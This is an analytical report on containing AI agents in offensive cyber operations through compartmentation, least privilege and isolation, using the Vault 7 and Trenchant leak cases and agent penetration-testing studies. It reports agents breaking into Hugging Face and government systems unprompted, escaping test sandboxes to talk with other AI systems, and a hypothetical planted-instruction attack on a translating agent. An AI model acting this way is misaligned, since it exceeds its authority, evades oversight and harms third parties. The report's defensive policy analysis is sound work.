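# Compartmentation and need-to-know for AI agents that conduct cyber operations

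## Need-to-know, compartments and cyber agents

Compartmentation means dividing a secret activity into parts so that no one participant knows all of it. Intelligence services and armed forces use it so that an insider can betray only the parts of an operation they have seen. An insider here is someone who uses legitimate access against the organisation's wishes, whether by selling documents, leaking them or going beyond orders.

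States are now preparing to hand parts of their offensive cyber operations (breaking into other people's computer systems to spy or to do damage) to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that takes many steps towards a goal. In 2026, as Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) recounts, agents with no instruction to attack anything broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and into Australian government computers. If an agent may misbehave like that, one response is to give it so little of an operation that its misbehaviour stays small. Whether this works depends on five premises:

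1. Serious harm requires material from more than one compartment.
2. An agent that has only part of the picture can still do its task.
3. Such an agent can still tell which targets and actions its orders cover.
4. Agents can neither deduce the withheld material nor pass it to one another.
5. Whoever or whatever holds the whole picture deserves more trust than the agents do.

No government or company appears to have published a trial of compartmented agents in a real cyber operation. The evidence comes from experiments, security theory, leaks by people, and incidents involving agents used for other tasks, so it only partly applies to cyber operations.

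### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

In the United States, the executive branch sets much of the policy on classified information. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) suggested that Congress might examine this practice. The central text is Executive Order 13526 (published on govinfo), which Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Under the order, a person may have access to classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know.

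Eligibility, usually called a clearance, concerns a person's trustworthiness and covers a whole level of secrecy. Need-to-know concerns whether a person needs a particular piece of information. The order defines it as a determination that a prospective recipient needs "specific classified information in order to perform or assist in" lawful and authorised government work. Somebody has to make that determination, and can make it badly. A new task can create a need-to-know, but high rank, curiosity and a top-secret clearance are not enough to establish one.

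In a hypothetical case, a military cyber unit reads the mail server of a foreign shipping ministry. All twelve members hold top-secret clearances. The linguist who translates the messages needs the text, the names of the officials and some idea of what her readers want to learn. She does not need to know which software flaw the unit used to enter the server, so the unit keeps the flaw and the code that uses it in a compartment. A compartment is a named body of information or tools with its own access list, separate from general clearance. This one's list has four names, and hers is not among them. A message then mentions that the ministry's technicians will soon replace some equipment. Whether this threatens the unit's access depends on the flaw. Someone must either add the linguist to the list or have her hand the message to one of the four. Handing it over is safer but slower, and it works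 only if she notices that the message matters.

The special access program is the closest thing to a compartment in the order, which does not define the term. Such a program protects a specific class of information with safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level. Only a few senior officials may create one unless the president authorises otherwise. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria for access will not protect it. They must also keep the number of programs to an absolute minimum, review each one yearly and admit a reasonably small number of people. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may exclude the staff of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, and admit only its director, so the restrictions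 reduce the number of overseers as well as the number of people who could betray the information.

Need-to-know has always been a compromise between the damage a leak could do and the damage caused when colleagues lack information. Agency heads must prevent unnecessary access to classified information, but they must also make it as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions for access. In an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, they may disclose it to people who do not meet those conditions, but must keep both the amount disclosed and the number of recipients small.

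Executive Order 13526 was written in 2009 without language models in mind, and its access rule covers persons. It treats computers separately, as "automated information systems" that store and process secrets and must keep unauthorised persons out. An agent fits that category, but it also reads material, draws conclusions from it and acts on them, as a cleared person does. It cannot meaningfully sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the order's sanctions, such as suspension without pay, have no effect on it. Of the order's conditions for access, need-to-know is the easiest to apply to an agent because it depends on the task.

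The US Army has a partial substitute for the eligibility check. According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent must receive "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before it gets a mission, under training standards comparable to those for personnel. This approval seems to certify competence more than trustworthiness, and it does not determine what a qualified agent should be allowed to see.

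### Least privilege and isolation

Need-to-know governs information. Under least privilege, which governs actions, a person or program gets only the permissions the task requires. Isolation is technical separation meant to stop two agents or systems from communicating. An organisation can have any one of these without the others.

Suppose the unit gives the linguist's job to an agent. The agent receives only the ministry's messages, as need-to-know requires, but its account can also delete mail on the ministry's server. This arrangement satisfies need-to-know but violates least privilege. Even an agent that holds no secrets could ruin the operation or cause unauthorised damage.

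Now suppose that the account has read-only access to the unit's entire file store, including the exploit and the list of other targets. Moving the agent to a network with no outside connection would add useful isolation, but it would not restore the compartment, because the agent could still read files inside that network that it should not see.

Isolation can fail while the other two controls hold. Two agents may each have the right files and permissions but still be able to write to the same log. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026) reports a similar warning from Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He said that in recent incidents at three AI companies, agents under test broke out of their sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and exchanged information with other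 AI systems.

Mathew argued for least privilege. He wanted clearly defined limits on what autonomous systems may do, because about 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the top-secret network, and one system's actions could affect all of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, gave related advice to organisations that face hostile agents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, its recommendations include least-privilege access and segmented networks, a mild form of isolation. Both sets of advice focus on what an agent can do and reach, and neither addresses what an organisation should tell its own agent.

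### What an offensive operation keeps secret

An offensive cyber operation has roughly five kinds of secret, and they differ in who needs them and in what their loss would cost.

- The target, and the reason for choosing it. The name of the network tells an adversary where to look for intruders. The reason can be more damaging still, since it may expose the human source or the war plan that pointed to that network.
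- Exploits: code or techniques that use a software flaw to gain access. One exploit may serve many operations, so a single exposure can end all of them once the software's maker repairs the flaw. A thief can also reuse it, which is part of what made Vault 7, the CIA's loss of its hacking tools, so serious.
- Credentials and relay infrastructure: the passwords and keys that open the target's systems, and the intermediate machines that stand between the operators and the target. If two operations share a relay, the discovery of one can lead an investigator to the other.
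- The collected data. Besides what it contains, which may include the private correspondence of people of no intelligence interest, it reveals what the service is able to read.
- Other operations on the same network. A sister agency or an ally may already be inside.

Need-to-know complicates deconfliction, in which services check that separate operations do not interfere with one another, because somebody has to compare secrets that the teams may not share. A team or an agent may have to avoid something whose existence it is not cleared to know about. Agents increase the risk of interference. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* lists unintended interference with other American operations among the possible results of losing control of an agent, along with military escalation and damage to bystanders.

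In the shipping ministry example, the linguist needs the collected data and a little information about the target. The developer who maintains the exploit doesn't need the messages and often doesn't need the ministry's name. The operation's planner needs nearly everything on the list.

### The parts of an agent

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes agents as programs, often built on large language models, that carry out a user's tasks autonomously. An agent's internal structure matters for compartmentation because an access list can apply to some parts of the agent and not others.

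| Part | What it is | What a compartment can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that make up the model | Very little during a task; the organisation's main choice comes earlier, when it picks the model and any further training data |
| Context | All the text and data that an instance has in front of it while it works | Nearly everything, if the organisation controls what enters |
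| Memory | Notes and files that outlast a single context | Which files an instance can open and add to |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a remote connection | Which tools are available, with which permissions, and what information they return |
| Instances | Running copies of a model, which can share weights and have different contexts | Which copy receives which material |
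| Planner and workers | The agent or person that divides an operation into tasks, and the agents that carry them out | How much of the plan each worker receives |

A harness is the software around the model that assembles its context and carries out its requests to use tools. Most of the restrictions in the table would have to operate in the harness or in the systems behind it. An organisation can build its own harness even if it did not build the model. At Army Cyber Command, a team of about ten people develops the agents and the harnesses together, the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at a conference covered in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026).

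In one respect, agents suit need-to-know better than people do. If a new instance has an empty memory and narrow tools, the only secrets it has from the operation are those in its context, and the unit can keep an exact record of them. An operator can also shut down an instance and start another without the material, whereas a person cannot unlearn what they learned in a compartment. Formal access labels, which specify where data may go, could automate part of this work.

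Knowledge in a model's weights is harder to compartment. Every instance can draw on what the model learned in training about software flaws, foreign networks or the habits of intelligence services, and limiting the documents an instance may read does not remove that knowledge. Further training on secret material would make this worse. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that when one of his command's agents makes an error, it is taught the right way and then "goes back in and re-trains itself". He did not specify what the retraining changes. An ordinary access list can contain the lesson if the retraining changes written instructions, but if it changes the weights, a lesson from one operation could reach every later instance that runs on them, including instances in other compartments.

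Using several instances of one model raises a related difficulty. The people admitted to a compartment have separate loyalties, whereas instances of one model share their weights and so, presumably, many of their dispositions, even when their contexts differ. Dividing information among the instances therefore does not make one an independent check on another.

### Who uses or prepares cyber agents in late 2026

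Most of the cyber-agent work that American officials have confirmed is defensive. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs in the cyber force, such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. DefenseScoop reported that by August the command had 17 agentic "mission elements" and cyber protection elements searching the Defense Department's own network every day, and its agents had also taken on red-team roles, in which a friendly force plays the attacker. The command had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

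On 12 October Eubank announced that the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, made up of agents (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). The task force trains the agents in a sandbox, then gradually lets them into the Army's part of the network. Eubank said that so far none had strayed. He said the command treats each agent like a human operator, allows it "to do so much" and no more, and reduces the guardrails step by step as the agents learn.

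The division into work roles is the closest thing to compartmentation in any of these statements. Eubank's reported remarks concern what agents may do and who checks their work. They do not establish that a host-analyst agent lacks the information that an exploitation-analyst agent has. It would be easy to give each role its own access list, as the Army would for a person in the same job.

Official statements about attack are more general. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Eubank speaks of applying the agents' capabilities to securing, defending or attacking a network, and adds that a human is in the loop for all work at present. At US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for military cyber operations, chief AI officer Brigadier General Reid Novotny has the task of bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios'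 *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He told Axios that the command would never unleash a tool with no human in the loop. He is also building infrastructure that lets operators swap one company's model for another's, or for an open one made in China. Compartments in such a system would have to be built into the software around the model, because they could not depend on the training of any single model.

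The evidence about the most secret networks is second-hand. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises a Politico report that cites three people familiar with the effort. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals-intelligence service, reportedly announced a joint task force in an internal email. Its job is to assess how commercial models can run safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification.

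The NSA's reported use of Mythos has a similar standing. Anthropic released the Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using it for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers placed at the agency. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* notes that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, that Anthropic did not comment, and that it was unclear whether the model had been used in any active campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* carry the same story, so the three accounts amount to one source. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports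 a separate, defensive use, in which Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test, according to a US official who spoke to the press.

An NSA official confirmed on the record to Defense One (2026) that the agency has had conversations with industry, but did not disclose which models it uses. The outlet notes that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls or running a version inside a government environment. The difference matters greatly for compartments because, in the first arrangement, the company may hold a record of everything that went into the model's contexts. It would then be a participant in the operation, and its own need-to-know would have to be settled.

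Private firms may soon conduct cyber operations as well as supply models. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 orders a program under which authorised companies would conduct such operations against foreign criminal groups, with federal control and oversight. Just Security finds nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents. Other states and criminals already use AI agents in attacks. The Just Security article cites a China-linked espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, that ran on the company's Claude model with little human input. MeriTalk reports that CISA said on 30 November 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents involving agent frameworks built for attack.

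The most detailed account of an American agent meant for attack concerns ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program that may not have produced a tool yet. Biddle published the account in October 2026, drawing on contractor documents. The program is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and its agents would move through an adversary's systems on their own and disable or delete what they identify as targets. Part of this is also public in a July 2026 contracting notice and on the project page of the nonprofit that manages the work. The page specifies "minimal human oversight", which is in tension with Eubank's assurance about humans in the loop, though he was describing present practice and the page describes a future requirement. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* places the program in early prototyping, with an assessment event for vendors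 in early October.

ECHOTRIBBLE would be a hard case for need-to-know. Help Net Security reports that operators could set in advance what to attack and where, and that the agents would then report back as little as possible. An agent that works on an adversary's machines and seldom contacts its operators has to carry its share of the operation's secrets. When it finds something it cannot interpret, it has little chance to refer the question to someone on the access list, as the linguist did.

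## What compartments protect against: the Vault 7 loss and a divided operation

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a large collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. A CIA task force reported on the loss that October. Its findings are probably the best public evidence of what an intelligence service can lose when it does not compartment its cyber secrets. The thief was a person, so the case is better evidence about secrets and access lists than about AI agents.

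### An undivided store of tools

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is public only as a redacted excerpt. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, obtained it from the Justice Department after it was used as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The task force concluded that a CIA employee had taken the material in the spring of 2016. It could narrow the amount only to between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because nobody had been monitoring what users did on DevLAN, the network on which the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its tools.

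The CIA did not notice the theft for almost a year, until WikiLeaks made its announcement. The task force wrote that if the thief had instead passed the data to a foreign government that kept quiet, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss. An unnoticed loss is worse than one discovered at once, because the service keeps using tools that an adversary can already recognise.

DevLAN lacked several safeguards, including compartments. "Most of our sensitive cyber weapons were not compartmented", the task force wrote. Users also shared administrator passwords, contrary to least privilege, and could access old material indefinitely. The network had no effective controls on portable drives. With so many weaknesses, nobody can tell how much of the loss compartments alone would have prevented.

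DevLAN had nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA monitored its main office network, but it let the units that ran "mission systems" such as DevLAN largely decide how to police them, partly for speed. A similar conflict of interest could arise with agents. At Army Cyber Command, the small team that builds the agents also builds the harnesses, which would have to enforce many of the compartments.

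The task force's Recommendation A5 called for "segmentation of knowledge, tools, and people", with strict need-to-know for exploits and offensive tools. The task force judged both the threat to this information and its vulnerability to be exceptional. Executive Order 13526 requires much the same finding before an official may create a special access program. Segmenting knowledge matters because much of what WikiLeaks had released by then was user and training guides, which can expose an agency's methods even if the code stays secret.

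### Would compartments have stopped Schulte?

The employee was Joshua Schulte, who wrote tools at the center from 2012 to 2016 and for a time helped administer one of its servers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* sets out the events from court documents and trial evidence. In March 2016, after disputes between Schulte and another developer, the CIA moved him to a different branch, and he lost his rights over a project. In April he used his administrator powers to restore those rights. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of all administrator powers from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly kept some of his access, and on 20 April he used it to copy the center's entire tool development archives from the backups.

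DevLAN therefore did have access lists of a kind, and the CIA had taken Schulte off the project's list. That list failed because he could edit it, and because the backups held a copy of everything the lists were supposed to keep apart. More compartments of the same sort, with the same administrators and backups, would probably not have stopped him. They might have stopped an ordinary developer by limiting him to the tools he worked on. The task force's recommendation covered people and physical infrastructure as well as tools, which suggests that it recognized this problem.

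The same weakness could easily reappear in a system of agents. Suppose a unit gives each agent its own folder but saves all their working notes in one archive so it can restart them after a fault. Any agent or technician with access to the archive then has access to every compartment.

The case took three trials. In 2020 a jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and making false statements, and in 2022 another jury convicted him of stealing and transmitting the files. He defended himself at the second trial and argued that "hundreds of people had access" to the material, as TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history* recounts. The argument did not persuade the jury, but it points to a less obvious benefit of compartments. If only four people can open a file, an investigator has four suspects. A long access list exposes the secret to more people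 and also makes a thief harder to identify.

A third jury convicted him in 2023 on charges involving child sexual abuse images. Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in February 2024, and the leak accounted for most of the term. *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes the sentence as the longest to date for disclosing defence information outside traditional spying. The government put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars. Furman doubted that anyone would ever know the full extent of the damage, but had "no doubt it was massive", according to Fortune (2024).

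### The Gold folder

The Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code, was better protected than the rest of DevLAN. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive, but the CIA task force assessed with moderate confidence that the archive did not include Gold. The task force cited the folder's better protection and its size, several terabytes, which made it harder to take. It also noted that WikiLeaks had published older code from elsewhere on the network, even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to exploit.

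The same thief faced two stores on the same network and probably did not take the better-protected one, the Gold folder. This is weak evidence that compartments work, because the folder's size could also explain why it was not taken. WikiLeaks's choice of what to publish suggests that it lacked the folder, but doesn't explain why. Which explanation is better depends on the total amount taken, which the task force could not determine. If it was 180 gigabytes, Gold may simply have been too big. Protection is the better explanation if it was 34 terabytes, since someone who removed that much could probably have taken several more.

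The public excerpt also does not describe the protection, which may have been a short access list or something else. The task force assessed what WikiLeaks possessed in 2017, before any trial. The Justice Department has since described the theft as covering the "entire" development archives, without specifying whether they included Gold.

### A leak from the top

Peter Williams still had his access when he stole from Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. He was an executive there and became general manager in October 2024. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he took at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contracts were worth up to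 $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports from court papers that Williams had "super user" access, which let him view all data, logs and activity on the network. It is hard to see why a general manager would need this, since he can learn what he has to know, which products the company sells and whether they work, without opening the code. Under the executive order, rank alone does not establish a need-to-know. But according to his lawyer, the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and if so the order's access rule did not apply to them.

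At lower levels, Trenchant did divide its work, with separate teams for exploits against Google's Chrome browser and Apple's iOS, according to a TechCrunch report that Uren (2025) cites in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. When the company investigated a leak, it fired a developer it suspected of leaking Chrome exploits. He said that he worked only on iOS and could not open the Chrome material. If he was telling the truth, the division had worked and checking the access list should have cleared him, but Williams himself was in charge of the investigation.

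The damage is hard to measure. Williams admitted to a loss of $35 million, a figure based on his own estimate of what only two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors sought that sum in restitution, but the court set the total at $11.3 million, as Zetter Zero Day reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. His lawyer told the court he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. The US Treasury says the broker resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the US Attorney says foreign actors "likely used" the exploits against numerous victims, but she was speaking as a prosecutor, and the evidence about the harm is under seal.

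Even on the defence's account, Williams sold dangerous material, all of it from one category of secret. Nothing in the public record suggests that the broker also received a list of targets, a password or the address of a relay machine. A buyer of exploits does not need these, because he has his own targets.

Stolen or reused exploits can also spread from one group to another. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* describes a set of tools that Russian state actors used against Ukrainians and that criminals later used more widely. The article does not connect the kit to Williams, but it illustrates why a service cannot assume that a leaked exploit will stay with whoever first obtains it.

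### The argument for dividing agents

The case for compartmented agents assumes that some agent will eventually go wrong and that nobody can reliably predict which one. If dividing the operation keeps the resulting harm small, a state can use agents it does not fully trust.

That conclusion depends on all five of the premises set out at the start, and they fail in different ways.

The remaining harm being small depends on premise 1, that serious harm requires material from more than one compartment. If one compartment is enough for the worst outcome, that outcome is still possible after the division. It may become more likely, because there are more agents that could go wrong.

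Premise 2 is that an agent with only part of the information can still do its task. If agents keep failing for lack of information, their unit will probably soon add material to their contexts until they succeed. After a few months, the compartments may remain in the rules but no longer limit what the agents see. The CIA task force blamed the Vault 7 loss partly on a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The developers presumably believed, perhaps correctly, that open access helped them build better tools.

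Premise 3 is that the agent can still tell which targets and actions its orders cover. It concerns damage that the compartments themselves might cause, since an agent that does not know that a machine is off limits, or does not know why, may attack it in good faith.

Premise 4 is that agents can neither deduce the withheld material nor pass it to one another. If they can do either, the unit has divided its files but not what the agents know. The Schulte and Williams cases provide little evidence on this point, because both could open the files and did not have to deduce anything or recruit a colleague.

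Both cases bear on premise 5, that whoever can see the whole operation deserves more trust than the agents do. Schulte was an administrator and Williams ran the company, so each could see across the compartments that confined other people. A group of agents also needs a person or system to assign tasks and maintain access lists. If that person or system is no more trustworthy than the agents, dividing the work only moves the risk from the agents to whoever coordinates them.

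None of the premises has to hold perfectly. A compartment is still better than an open file store even if the agent can sometimes see information outside it, unless the unit assumes the compartment is sealed and gives the agent more freedom as a result.

### An invented operation

We can test premise 1 on the earlier example of the shipping ministry. Suppose the unit now runs the operation with five worker agents and a human planner. One agent studies the ministry's network and staff and knows why the government is interested. Another maintains the exploit in a laboratory and has never been told the ministry's name. A third looks after the relay machines and the stolen credentials, and a fourth translates the messages. The fifth has a list of other operations on the same network, including one by an ally, and tells the planner only whether to proceed or wait.

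Each agent has exactly one compartment. The table lists harms that an agent could cause, deliberately or by mistake, and the material it would need to cause them. It assumes that the agent can send something out of the unit's systems.

| Harm | What the agent must hold | Compartments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking the exploit | Exploit | One |
| Warning the ministry that someone is reading its mail | Target | One |
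| Exposing the relay machines, and other operations that use them | Infrastructure | One |
| Publishing the officials' private letters | Collected data | One |
| Giving the unit's own government false translations | Collected data | One |
| Revealing that an ally is inside the same network | Other operations | One |
| Using the exploit on an unauthorised target through the unit's relays | Exploit, infrastructure | Two |
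| Destroying the ministry's mail | Target, infrastructure | Two |
| Telling the ministry who broke in, how and why | Target, exploit, infrastructure | Three |
| Deliberately sabotaging the ally's operation | Other operations, target, infrastructure | Three |
| Breaking into an outside system with skills learned in training | Nothing from the operation | None |

Premise 1 is false as a general claim. An agent needs access to only one compartment to disclose any one of the five secrets, and some of these disclosures would be among the worst things that could happen to the unit, above all the leak of an exploit that many operations share.

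The premise holds up much better for harms that involve using the unit's capabilities. To attack an unauthorised target, an agent needs a way in and a route to the victim. The exploit agent in its isolated laboratory has a way in but no route. An attack requires two compartments only if the relays are the sole way out. If the laboratory had an ordinary internet connection, the exploit agent could attack somebody without the relays, although the victim could more easily trace the attack to the unit.

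A harm that requires several compartments may still require only one agent. Somebody has to combine the exploit, the relays and the target at the moment of entry for the operation to happen. In the example, the planner does this personally. If the unit delegates it to a sixth agent, that agent has three compartments and can by itself cause several of the harms in the table. The unit could reduce the risk by giving the agent a tool that it can run but cannot read, copy or point at another machine. Such a tool would take effort to build, and the agent would be less able to adapt if the ministry's network differed from what the planner expected. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents, which are supposed to find and disable targets on their own, could hardly work under this restriction.

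Compartments may increase the harm from false translations. If only one agent reads the messages, nobody else can notice when it leaves out a sentence or invents one. A second translator would catch many such errors, but would also double the number of agents with access to private letters. Neither Section A5 of the CIA report, which emphasizes theft, nor the Schulte case offers guidance on this.

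The harm in the last row resembles the Hugging Face break-in. An agent with enough skill and an outside connection can do this kind of harm even if its context contains nothing about the operation. Withholding information will not prevent it, but least privilege and isolation might, by leaving the agent without the tools or connection it would need.

### Smaller losses, more often

To see what the unit gains from the division, suppose that each agent has a 1 in 100 chance (an invented figure) of going wrong during the operation, however much material it holds, and that the agents go wrong independently.

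If one agent has all five compartments, the unit has a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If five agents have one compartment each, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. A leak is then almost five times as likely, but it typically exposes a fifth as much. If the compartments are equally valuable and their losses add up, the expected loss is the same in both cases, because five agents create five 1 percent chances of losing a fifth of the total.

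Dividing the operation makes harms that need two particular compartments much less likely. Both agents have to go wrong, so the probability falls from 1 in 100 to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. They would also have to combine what they have.

Compartments therefore help the unit most if its secrets would do more damage leaked together than separately. A foreign service that learns the target, the exploit and the relays can reconstruct the whole operation and perhaps identify others, which is worse for the unit than three unrelated leaks. Compartments help much less if one secret accounts for most of the possible damage. If that secret is the exploit, keeping it in a separate compartment from the translations does not make the exploit agent less likely to leak it.

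Vault 7 was a loss of the latter kind. The stolen archives consisted mainly of tools and documents about tools, so separating the tools from the target lists would not have prevented most of the damage. The CIA would have had to separate the tools from one another and give each developer access to only a few. Likewise, an agent that maintains exploits should have access only to the one it is working on.

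The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the agents fail independently. Five instances of one model share their weights, so a fault that affects one may affect them all at the same time. In the extreme case, where either all of the agents go wrong or none does, the chance that both members of a pair go wrong rises back to 1 in 100, and the harm then depends on whether they can combine their material. Five people from different backgrounds are not fully independent either, but it would be surprising if they all became disloyal at once.

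### Agents and people as insiders

Security services have built their defences against insiders around people, and some of these defences carry over to agents better than others.

The clearest advantage of agents is that the unit can delete an agent's context and notes after a task, whereas people keep their memories. In 2018, after months in jail, Schulte sent a reporter classified information about the CIA's development network and the number of employees in particular groups. At least some of this could have come from memory, and removing someone from an access list doesn't erase what they remember.

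Deletion works only if the unit knows where all the copies are. Some may be in backups, in the notes of other agents or in the records of the company that supplies the model. The unit will also want to keep a log, because without one it could be unable to say how much it had lost, like the CIA, which could not tell whether it had lost 180 gigabytes or 34 terabytes. But a complete log of every agent's context records the whole operation. The best compromise is probably to keep the log under a separate access list that excludes the agents and the people who run them, and to set a date for deleting it.

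An agent's material, however, is very easy to copy. Someone who steals an agent's context gets every message word for word, while someone who recruits a human translator gets what she remembers, with gaps and mistakes. The unit itself may also start fifty instances with the same instructions to save time, which creates fifty places where the material could leak. People may not notice these temporary copies, although they tend to notice when an access list grows from four names to fifty-four.

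Copying need not hamper an investigation if the unit keeps records of exactly which instances received a document and when. With those records, "hundreds of people had access" would be a poor defence. They would help the unit find the source of a leak, but would not get the document back.

Penalties deter people, if imperfectly, but have no obvious equivalent for agents. The unit can shut an instance down, but it also does that after every successful task. The lack of penalties may matter more than the cases of Schulte and Williams suggest. Schulte kept leaking from jail, and Williams kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him, according to the Justice Department. But penalties may have deterred far more people, who considered selling an exploit, decided against it and so don't appear in court records.

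The threat of punishment still applies to everyone around the agent, including its operators and the administrators of the access lists. A unit that replaces eleven of its twelve cleared people with agents has fewer people who might steal from it, but also fewer whom punishment could deter and fewer who might report a colleague.

Vetting is the defence that changes most. It relies on signs of trouble in a person's life, such as debts, grievances or unexplained wealth. Both cases had such signs. Schulte had fallen out with a colleague and misused his administrator powers, and the CIA task force found that the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs. Williams had worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency, which would normally count in his favour, but he spent more than $700,000 on holidays while stealing from his employer. He also told the court about depression,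 burnout and financial difficulties, though prosecutors pointed out that he had earned over $2.25 million in those years.

Investigators cannot check an agent's bank account for suspicious payments, as they can a person's. An agent may also go wrong for reasons that have no close human equivalent, such as following an instruction planted in a message it is translating. A ministry official who suspected surveillance could try to subvert the agent simply by writing such a message. In this respect the collected data is more dangerous to an agent than to a linguist, who would recognise the message as odd and report it.

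The unit can test the agent far more thoroughly than it could test a person. It can run the same model through thousands of invented operations that give it opportunities to leak information or exceed its orders, and count how often it does so. The results apply to every instance of that model, which saves a great deal of work but also means that a wrong result affects every instance. The results are reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the real operation.

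After the Williams case, Uren expected governments to press private exploit developers for stronger personnel security, since governments could not do without the private sector. Stronger personnel security makes sense for a company that employs people, but it would help much less at a company that gives the same work to agents. That company would have to rely more on limiting what each agent can see and do.

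## How much of the picture an agent needs to succeed

Premise 2, that an agent can do its task with only part of the picture, clearly holds for some jobs, such as translation. A whole intrusion is harder to divide, because what the intruder finds at one step often determines what is worth trying next.

Most of the evidence comes from penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. None of the experiments below withheld information to keep it secret, but researchers have varied how much their agents knew, and agents have sometimes lost information by accident. Both situations give some idea of how much a missing fact hurts an agent's performance.

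### Why each step depends on earlier ones

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax as its example. The attackers broke into two public web servers, found unprotected passwords on one of them, used these to reach internal databases, and took the data from 48 of them. If one agent had handled the web servers and another the databases, the first would have had no obvious reason to report a stray file of passwords. Without it, the second would have been looking for another way in.

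An agent also benefits from knowing what has failed. The researchers built a system, also called Incalmo, and set it to attack a network modelled on Equifax's. The first web server it entered was a dead end, so it moved on to the other. A new agent that took over without knowing this might have started with the same server again. In another test network, a run with a small model lost 35 minutes by breaking into all 15 outside servers twice.

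*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how penetration testers search widely at first and then follow the most promising path. They keep deciding along the way whether to go on or turn back. An agent that knows only its own path cannot make that decision well, because it has nothing to compare the path with.

### What a short description is worth

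*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how withholding the public description of a software flaw affects an agent's ability to exploit it. The agent, built on GPT-4, had a browser and a terminal and faced 15 known flaws in real software in a sealed test environment. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) in at least one of five tries when given the descriptions, but only one (7 percent) without them.

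The agent without descriptions identified the right flaw in a third of the cases, but it could exploit only one of the five it found. The description therefore seems to have helped the agent with more than finding the flaw. Without it, the agent also tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it rather than go back and consider other types.

The 87 percent figure is generous because it counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. A single try succeeded 40 percent of the time. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent in a real operation often gets only one try at a given stage, since the defenders may notice it.

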